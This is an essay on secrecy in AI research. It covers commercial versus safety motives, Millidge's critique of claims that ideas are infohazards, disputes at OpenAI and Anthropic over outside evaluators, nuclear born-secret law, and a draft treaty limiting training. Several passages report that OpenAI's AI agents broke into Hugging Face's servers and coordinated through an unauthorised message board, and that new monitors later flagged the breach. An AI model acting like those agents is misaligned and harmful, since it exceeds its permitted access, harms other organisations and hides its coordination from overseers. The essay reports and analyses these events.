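IBM's score is weaker evidence because a safety motive could also explain it. Its models are not at the frontier, so it may have less information that would be dangerous to disclose. Wan and colleagues point instead to its customers, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

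### Where the two motives part

Silence about a profitable method could come from concern for safety or for profit, so the useful evidence comes from decisions where the two favor different choices. Readers can identify these decisions by asking three questions.

One way to tell safety secrecy from commercial secrecy is to check whether the holder also refrains from using the insight. A company that considers a training method too dangerous for others could decline to train with it, at least until it has better safeguards, though this would cost it money. DeepMind's embargo involved no such sacrifice, because Google kept building Gemini. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, which is a real but temporary cost.

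MIRI's current position restricts use much more. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually to stop it. They also ask how developers could better protect their algorithmic secrets. In this proposal, secrecy supports a limit on use instead of replacing it. However, MIRI sells no AI, so it gives up less by sincerely holding this position than Google would.

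A company can fail this test and still be sincere, because it may believe that a less careful developer will take the lead if it holds back. But Bostrom's argument for secrecy requires the company to use its lead to take precautions. The transparency index includes a question about how a company divides its computing power among its teams. A full answer would help show whether the company is using its lead this way, but computing power is one of the topics on which companies disclose least.

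One way to tell safety secrecy from commercial secrecy is to check whether a company releases safety findings that embarrass it. Google did badly on this test in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page model card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It called the first release a "preview", but the public could already use it.

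OpenAI did better when it revealed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, although an intrusion at another company is hard to keep secret for long. It later dismissed three safety researchers over "sensitive information", which makes its record harder to judge.

An embarrassing finding can also be good advertising, as when a warning that a model hacks alarmingly well shows customers how powerful it is. Publishing a finding that makes the company look careless or mistaken is better evidence of a safety motive. One such finding appeared in November 2026 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact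 non-public information from the review, but it allowed the disagreement to appear.

One test of a company's secrecy is whether it accepts outside review of what it withholds. This is fairer to the company than demanding publication, because a reviewer can check whether information is dangerous without passing it to competitors. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It offered evaluators deep access as a substitute for publishing either kind, and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's.

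Access is of limited use if the company also controls the conclusions. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that established evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves a right to approve newcomers' reports until those evaluators know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

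METR's report on Anthropic's research shows how far such an arrangement can go. METR saw the evidence, published its main conclusions and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. When the British committee asked for the redacted parts, White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined. In her letter of December 4, 2026, she called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, a trade-off she said the company continued to assess.

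Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

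His request is close to an ideal test, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI and could accelerate a competitor only through a leak. That risk is real, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few members read the report in a closed room. If it refused even that, the danger of acceleration would be a hard reason to defend.

A company can also pass the test with one reviewer and fail it with another. In September 2026, a month before announcing METR's access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

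### If the motive does not matter

A defender of secrecy can accept all this and reply that secrecy protects the public whatever its motive. If Google keeps a dangerous method secret to beat OpenAI, the method still takes longer to reach criminals and careless developers. The profit motive may even be more reliable than concern about safety, since a company that earns money from a secret will keep paying to protect it after the employees who worried about safety have left.

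This is the best reply to the economic objection, and it is partly right. If Google had kept the transformer secret, powerful language models would probably have arrived later. How much later is unclear, because the original experiments needed only one machine with eight chips.

But commercial secrecy protects whatever is profitable to hide, including harmless sales figures and unflattering test results. It also ends when giving a method away pays better than keeping it, as when DeepSeek published R1. If the profits from a secret pay for more training, secrecy could also help the most advanced models improve faster, even while everyone else falls behind. In the article by 许, the computer scientist Emma Pierson similarly said that both published and secret research may hasten the arrival of models that raise serious safety problems.

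No one seems to have published a measurement of whether commercial secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods, but a researcher could attempt one using DeepMind's new rules. She could record how long competitors took to adopt DeepMind's methods before and after the rules changed, counting from the day DeepMind first used each method internally, and make the same comparison for a laboratory whose rules stayed the same. If the average rose from 6 months to 12 for DeepMind and from 6 to 8 for the other laboratory, the rules would account for about four of the six extra months.

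The embargo alone could delay a method by at most six months, or less if competitors found it themselves sooner. Any longer delay would have to come from papers that DeepMind blocked outright. The delay would support the defender's case only if it affected methods that are actually dangerous and DeepMind's own progress did not speed up. The study should also measure how long flaws in secret methods went unnoticed. Most of the necessary dates are in companies' internal records. An evaluator with an employee's access could collect them and publish the averages without revealing any methods.

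## Who judges what is dangerous, and who can check the judgment

A claim of danger can be mistaken even when nobody profits from it. Beren Millidge's 2023 essay against overusing secrecy criticised AI safety researchers, most of whom he assumed meant well, rather than companies with a product to protect. He argued that someone who decides an idea is too dangerous to share also shuts out the people who could tell her she is wrong.

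### A claim that outsiders cannot test

Suppose a safety researcher thinks of a way to make neural networks learn faster and keeps it to herself. Nobody can tell her that someone tried it years ago or that it has an obvious flaw. An experiment might show whether the idea works, which is hard to judge in machine learning from how an idea sounds, but she does not run one because she does not want to advance AI. She also sees little point in a long literature search, since she does not plan to use the idea. She therefore goes on believing that she has made a dangerous discovery and that such discoveries are easy to make.

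Millidge wrote that people had many times told him about ideas they called "super infohazardous", and that when he later heard the details, he recognised methods that had been public for years. The methods had produced mixed results, which was why few people used them and why their rediscoverers had never heard of them. He added that gaps in the literature are misleading because failures are hard to publish, so several doctoral students may have tried and dropped an idea that nobody seems to have tried.

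Millidge next argued that announcing a dangerous secret can raise a person's status, because it implies that she has powerful ideas and is responsible enough not to use them. Boasting about a discovery is normally risky because other people will test it, but nobody can test a discovery that is kept secret. He compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against a stock, so its price stays too high. In an analogy he called highly uncharitable, he also described a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to start the businesses.

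The incentive is easy to write down. If a false claim earns its maker standing worth *g*, exposure would cost her *d*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, she gains from making the claim whenever

*g* > *qd*

If a lie has a 10% chance of being exposed, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. If secrecy reduces that chance to zero, no penalty is large enough. Millidge's argument does not depend on anyone lying, because honest people also keep making mistakes when they never learn of them.

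He concluded that people claim danger too often. A hypothetical example shows how much a lack of feedback could matter. Suppose that one of 100 promising ideas is new and would speed up AI. A researcher has a 90% chance of recognising it, but also a 20% chance of mistaking each of the other 99 for a dangerous discovery. On average, she will withhold about 21 ideas, and only about one in 23 of her claims of danger will be right. If feedback cuts her false alarm rate to 2%, she will withhold about three ideas, and nearly a third of her claims will be right.

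An absolutist can accept these figures and still argue that containing one catastrophic idea justifies withholding 20 harmless ones. That may be true, depending on what the 20 were worth. Millidge thought secrecy was especially harmful to safety research. Far more people work on making AI capable, and they were used to sharing results and building on them, so secrecy among safety researchers would slow the field that was already slower. The contrast has weakened since he wrote, because companies such as Google DeepMind now publish less. Even if withholding the ideas is justified, an outsider who hears only that an idea is too dangerous to share learns very little about it.

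Millidge's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He described what he had personally observed and gave no counts. The ideas he heard about were probably also a biased sample, since people with really dangerous ideas would have been less likely to tell him. Several organisations could produce better evidence by opening their secret files from five years ago to a few specialists, who would count how many of the ideas were new at the time and how many worked.

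### From status to power

In an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. Senior people see more of them and usually decide which ideas count as dangerous, as Conjecture's chief executive did in his role as coordinator. Millidge saw no problem with this if rank matched skill at judging danger, but he expected status to matter more than skill in practice.

The role also lets a gatekeeper avoid questions. A leader can say the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share, and then nobody can show that they are bad. Employees forbidden to discuss what they were told cannot find out whether their manager gave each of them a different explanation. Millidge warned that managers could use secrecy norms against whistleblowers and to justify threats of dismissal. He treated this as a possible abuse by cynical people, separate from the honest mistakes that most of his essay is about.

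A common remedy is to let a group of trusted insiders see everything and give feedback. Millidge expected requests for rulings to overwhelm such a group. He also doubted that the prominent people in a young field will have most of its good ideas. Einstein made his early discoveries as a patent clerk, and could not have done so if physicists had circulated their work only among professors at a few elite universities. Most of the people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 were not experts in it that year. This is a good argument against letting only insiders do research, but a less convincing one against letting them review it, because a reviewer needs to recognise old or broken ideas, not come up with new ones.

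A gatekeeper may also have a stake in what is judged dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a dispute that followed when a researcher named Cunningham left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects, but wrote that OpenAI was the leading actor in AI as well as a research institution, and that "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". The company denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on economics.

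Kwon had a point, since a company that discovers a problem with its own product should do more than write a paper about it. But the principle has no obvious limit. It could lead a company to fix a problem before describing it publicly, or to withhold a finding because it would hurt the company. In both cases, outsiders would notice only that no paper had appeared.

### Millidge's four conditions

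Millidge did not want to abolish secrecy. He thought people should call an idea hazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers do not already know about it.
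4. It has no implications for safety, so it is purely a capability insight.

These conditions reverse the burden of proof in the weak version of absolutism by requiring the person who wants secrecy to justify it. They are consistent with Millidge's exception for a hundredfold speed-up, provided somebody has tested it properly. The table applies them to that example and several others.

| Information | Large advance? | Works at scale? | New? | No bearing on safety? | Hazardous under the conditions? |
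|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold speed-up, tested on a large model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same idea before anyone tests it | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A published technique that Conjecture has tried | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |
| MIRI's early theoretical insights | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps | No | No |
| A way to read a model's reasoning that also makes training ten times cheaper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

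The researcher with the untested speed-up may not call it hazardous until she has evidence that it works at scale, but getting that evidence takes a team and a lot of chips. By then, many more people know the secret, and somebody has trained a more capable model. Keeping the idea secret for a short time while a colleague checks it would avoid this. Conjecture did something similar when it investigated doubtful ideas as secret projects.

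The last row is harder to defend because it lets any safety benefit settle the question. It would be better to weigh the two effects, since a tenfold saving can still be dangerous when the same method helps people understand models. The conditions also apply only to capability insights. Instructions for making a pathogen would fail the first one, though Millidge presumably would not want anyone to publish them.

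The conditions about novelty and the size of the advance are the most useful because a knowledgeable colleague can often check them quickly, but someone has to ask that colleague. A researcher who applies all four conditions alone will judge more carefully than before but will still have nobody to correct her.

### How secrecy can shelter failure

Arthur Kantrowitz, the physicist whom Bostrom quoted on secrets and status, argued more broadly in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* that when countries compete to develop technology, the more open ones win in the long run. By openness he meant "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

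When two groups of engineers in a secret weapons programme disagree about a design, neither can ask outside experts for support, as they could in an open project. The people in charge settle the dispute, and they may prefer the design that suits their allies or spares them from admitting an earlier mistake. If they choose badly, few people outside the programme will know. Managers who do not have to justify themselves to outsiders also tolerate more waste and delay, and staff take the same habits to the next secret project. The damage should be worst in projects that attempt a great leap, because these usually involve several false starts that someone needs to admit.

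Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work very well for a short time. When a normally open society starts a secret project in an emergency, the people it recruits are used to open criticism, and they may not tolerate colleagues who exploit secrecy to advance themselves. This could explain why the Manhattan Project achieved so much in secret. He expected those habits to fade if the secrecy outlasted the emergency.

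The essay offers few concrete examples and even fewer sources, and some history counts against its argument. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academic researchers published it. The agency and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obvious decline. But this is weak evidence that they work well, because secrecy can also hide waste.

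Companies also seem to be a counterexample, because they normally develop products in secret and many do well. But their customers eventually test the product. If a company's secret research goes wrong, its next model will perform badly and people will buy a competitor's. This corrects mistakes about capability better than mistakes about safety, because an unsafe system may work well for a long time, as Bostrom observed in 2017. Kantrowitz's argument may therefore apply more to an AI company's safety work than to its training methods.

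The main disagreement is over whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. Suppose secrecy brings a project 10 units of benefit a year and does it 4 units of harm in the first year. If the harm stays at 4, the secrecy is worth keeping indefinitely. If it rises by 1 each year, secrecy does more harm than good from the eighth year on. Kantrowitz assumed that the harm grows, but nobody seems to have measured it, and secret agencies have survived for a long time, which suggests that it at least doesn't always grow fast.

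### MIRI's failed bet

MIRI looks like a good test of these arguments. It had no product to sell, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and was disappointed with the results. In a research push in 2020 and 2021, many people pursued a speculative idea. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, later wrote that the push was "absolutely the right bet" but "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

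Millidge and Kantrowitz might have predicted this outcome. A closed group spent a long time on an ambitious idea, and perhaps an outsider would have noticed early on that it could not work. But speculative projects usually fail whether or not they are secret, so one failure is weak evidence that secrecy was the cause. Suppose the project would have had a 20% chance of success in the open, and an observer thinks it equally likely that secrecy made no difference or that it halved that chance. The probability of failure was then 80% if secrecy was harmless and 90% if it was harmful, so learning that the project failed should raise the observer's probability that secrecy was harmful only from 50% to 53%.

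Comparing MIRI's secret projects with its public ones doesn't show whether secrecy caused the failure. The failed push was secret, while the employee counted two public projects as successes, the published work of the Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of goal-directed systems, and a recent book for the general public. But the employee judged the team partly by its influence on other researchers, which secret work can hardly have. MIRI may also have been more secretive about its riskier ideas, which were the most likely to fail anyway. Researchers who published freely have not worked out how to make advanced AI safe either.

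Outsiders cannot check whether the push was the right bet without knowing the idea and how promising it looked at the time. The employee also wrote that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances seemed "pretty calibrated", meaning that projects given a 20% chance succeed about one time in five. A record of such calibration would be good evidence of MIRI's judgment. MIRI could publish its estimates under code names without describing the projects, although outsiders would still have to trust its reports of which projects succeeded.

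The employee was answering someone who had asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and costs, with at least the type of project and the hours worked for anything too dangerous to describe. The employee replied that MIRI kept its research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that there was no complete list because MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one at length, and that it sought donors who would accept this.

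The answer was candid, and many organisations want the same freedom. But the person asking had assumed the figures were withheld because they were dangerous. Once an organisation is known to keep dangerous secrets, people may assume it withholds ordinary information for the same reason, even if it never says so, and they may ask fewer questions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had much more to protect than MIRI when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026. The background to the dispute was METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR.

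They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused on July 7 to 13. During the attack, the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

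*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

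The researchers gave their own accounts on October 8, in a joint letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him only orally that its reason was the way he communicated with METR. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not completed the request. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. According to Chan, the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

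In a letter, the fired OpenAI employees denied telling the technology news site *The Information* about worries that people could not properly monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the company's reasons for firing them pretexts and worried that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied their allegations and said it had not abandoned the commitment.

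Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported a more specific suspicion, that the researchers had leaked OpenAI's model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, identifies the person they were messaging as Greenblatt. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

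Greenblatt had therefore been both an authorised investigator and an outsider with whom staff had private conversations. Whether a message broke the rules could depend on when it was sent, what it contained and whether it was part of METR's investigation. People hiding a leak would likely use automatic deletion, but so would people who value their privacy. If the messages are gone, nobody can use them to prove either side right.

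On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. OpenAI seems not to have published a reply.

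### Protecting secrets and deterring warnings

If OpenAI's suspicion is correct, its rules worked as intended. A company that let staff send model designs to outsiders through private chats could not keep a dangerous training method from competitors. OpenAI also has reason to be wary of its staff, since the authorities have arrested one of its engineers, who is accused of bugging an executive meeting room and has pleaded not guilty.

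If the researchers are right, OpenAI used its secrecy rules to remove people who had worked with an outside evaluator or spoken openly about safety. The remaining staff did not know which account was true, but they saw that OpenAI had dismissed METR's main technical contact and two colleagues over "sensitive information" and would not say publicly what the information was. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, someone thinking of telling an evaluator about a dangerous fault could reasonably hesitate.

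Vague rules make employees more hesitant to speak to evaluators. Suppose an employee values her job at $2 million and thinks speaking to an evaluator carries a 5% chance of losing it. Speaking has an expected cost to her of $100,000, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. If clear rules reduced the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to $10,000. A company may have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, such as employees' privacy, possible lawsuits and the risk of repeating the secret. But it could still tell its staff which kinds of safety information they may always give an evaluator, and through which channel, without discussing the three researchers.

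OpenAI's reasons for dismissing staff have been unclear before. In 2024 the company reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and Silicon UK reported that it was not clear what the information was. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for keeping very powerful AI under control. The two cases give employees little help in working out what could get them dismissed, though they do not prove a policy of silencing safety staff.

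Staff can take their warnings to management, as two OpenAI employees did months before the Hugging Face breach, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cited *The New York Times*. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

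The warnings appear to have concerned a real weakness. Constantin reports that when OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI developed those monitors with hindsight, so the replay probably overstates what better monitoring would have achieved in July. Still, if the lawmakers' account is right, information that could have helped prevent the breach reached only the people who had a schedule to meet.

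### Credit, clearance and outside checks

Defenders of secrecy can reply that openness creates bad incentives too. A scientist who publishes a striking result gets the credit and perhaps a better job, while any harm falls on strangers. She therefore has a reason to underrate the danger, just as Millidge's researcher has a reason to overrate it. Bostrom and colleagues showed that when many people can publish the same finding, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Public statements of concern can also do damage. Al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

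This reply is right that neither side's judges are neutral. But if a scientist publishes a weak idea as a breakthrough, others can test it and correct the field's beliefs, and her reputation suffers. If she hides the same idea as too dangerous, nobody finds out. Secrecy does leave her more time to correct her decision, because she can release a harmless secret later but cannot take back a dangerous paper. Which advantage matters more depends on how often claims of danger are false and how serious the real dangers are.

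Defenders also point out that intelligence agencies and defence contractors have managed secrets through security clearance for decades. Few people conclude from the possibility of abuse that governments should publish everything. Similarly, most people think doctors should have the power to detain psychiatric patients, even though some doctors have misused it. Millidge and Kantrowitz mostly list ways that gatekeeping could go wrong, which does not show how often it does. Their arguments therefore support checks on gatekeepers better than they support having no gatekeepers.

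The comparison also suggests which checks are missing. In many countries, a patient can ask a court or tribunal to review a detention, and legislators can question intelligence officials behind closed doors. These reviewers do not work for the gatekeeper. Conjecture consulted trusted outsiders before publishing private research, but they could only block publication, not order it. OpenAI let METR investigate but kept the right to redact the report. Neither arrangement let outsiders overrule the company's decision to withhold information.

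Clearance could also address Millidge's complaint about feedback, if the people with access have a reason to find mistakes. A reviewer who owes her position to the gatekeeper may prefer to agree that an idea is dangerous. If an organisation instead gave her credit for each supposedly dangerous idea she traced to an old paper, people who made false claims would again risk being exposed, and nobody outside the organisation would need to learn the idea.

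## Secrecy enforced by law or treaty

The critics have mostly attacked voluntary secrecy. A company that withholds a dangerous method can still use it, its competitors often catch up within months, and its own managers decide what counts as dangerous. A defender of secrecy can accept all of this and conclude that secrecy should be compulsory. If restraint fails because competitors carry on, a law can bind every company in a country, and a treaty can bind every country that matters. Either can also restrict the research itself, so that fewer dangerous secrets exist. Governments have tried parts of this.

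### Secrets that nobody has to classify

Officials normally create a secret by classifying a document, but the US Atomic Energy Act makes some information secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home has therefore created a secret, even if she has never seen a government document.

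A similar law for AI would make the hundredfold training method secret as soon as the researcher thought of it, whatever she or her employer wanted. The law would still be a weak version of infohazard absolutism, because officials could release the method later, but it would carry fines and prison sentences.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent and the government thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The patent office then withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which bars the inventor from revealing the invention until the government lifts the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* gives inventors a right to compensation and sets penalties for disclosure.

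The government rarely lifts these orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that 5,680 were in force at the start of fiscal year 2017 and that the government rescinded 28 that year, about one in 200. The government issued 132 new ones, including 39 on private inventions in which it had no property interest. By September 2018 the total was 5,792, the highest in more than two decades. The Federation noted that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders could not tell how far the secrecy extended.

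This Act would do little about AI. It takes effect when an inventor applies for a patent, and AI companies often prefer to keep their methods secret. A company that did so could go on using its method without risking the secrecy order that a patent applicant might receive.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The born-secret rule has had one real test in court, over the article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months visiting weapons plants with the government's permission and interviewing staff. In March 1979 the magazine sent his draft to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department asked a federal court to stop publication.

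American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means forbidding a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted a "heavy presumption" against it and believed that an order blocking the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb would be the first of its kind in the country's history. He conceded that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He pointed out that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

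Judge Warren granted the injunction on March 28 because a higher court could correct a wrongful ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. His reasoning applied the absolutist's premise that publication is final. He added that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The case also shows how hard it is to test a claim of danger in court. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because accepting them would have meant agreeing not to publish. They therefore could not attend the closed hearing, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there. Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided that it would only add to the conflicting opinions.

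The secret came out despite the injunction. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government's own court papers had in effect confirmed Morland's design. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing what he had worked out from public sources, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it in September. The government gave up once other newspapers had published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The injunction had lasted about six months. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

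Warren distinguished the bomb-design case from that of the Pentagon Papers, whose publication the Supreme Court had allowed in 1971. Those documents described past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade their release. His reasoning would therefore apply more strongly to instructions for making a pathogen, which look more like a bomb design, than to evidence that a company skipped its safety tests, which looks much more like the Pentagon Papers.

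In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, finding that it threatened "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". A faster method for training AI does harm only if somebody builds a system with it and that system later causes damage. Warren also relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, so a government that wanted to block an AI paper would probably need a comparable statute first.

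Nuclear secrecy was also backed by practical barriers that AI secrecy lacks. Anyone who read Morland's article still needed a large industry and a team of specialists to build the weapon. The nearest equivalent for AI is the need for a large supply of chips, and the most detailed proposal for enforced secrecy starts with chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four work at MIRI, an institute that stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. The treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until they could do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join them.

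The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| New model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed techniques |
| New model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited |

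Sixteen H100 chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and would need about two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The coalition's technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

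Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the limits on training would not last without them. They cite the same estimate as Barnett, that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match today's 10<sup>24</sup> model in a little over four years. Developers could then legally build, without approval, the models the treaty was written to prevent. A single discovery could also match years of ordinary progress, as the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by about a factor of seven.

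Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training across scattered computers, or for getting round the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research Controls, a division of the technical body, would class each restricted activity as controlled (monitored) or banned. Countries could not allow anyone to carry out banned research, and could not help with it by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI in general.

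The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries to Research Controls. Every member country has a representative there, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If the researcher with the hundredfold speed-up reported her idea, it would be secret from the public but known to the two governments best able to exploit it. The limits on chips should make it hard for either to use the idea at scale, but both would already have it if the treaty collapsed.

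### Twenty-eight ways to check

When two governments distrust each other, each will want proof that the other has stopped. In June 2026 Scher listed 28 measures that could help provide it. Eight are aimed at secret projects and twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI developers. Five concern the use of known chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

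Some of the measures are familiar. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers in sensitive fields could submit their results for review, perhaps by an automated system, before publication. This would be a large change for computer scientists, who often share code publicly before a project is finished. Other measures are more intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability Scher admits is unproven.

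He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. A US programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer informants asylum and cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them reporting a violation. The treaty would give employees a much clearer right to speak than company rules about "sensitive information" do.

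The calculation that made secrets look hard to keep at Conjecture also suggests that large secret projects would be hard to hide from inspectors. If each member independently has a 5% chance of reporting the project, a project of thirty people has only a 21% chance of staying hidden, while a project of two has a 90% chance. As AI systems do more of the research, projects will need fewer people and so will be less likely to be reported.

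The biggest gap in enforcement is small experiments. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed less hardware than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty leaves even clusters twice as large unmonitored.

Scher suggests looking for hidden research when a team tests its method at scale, since it would still need a big cluster to do that. Inspectors could review the training code on the big clusters they monitor and look for undeclared methods. This should work unless the team also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

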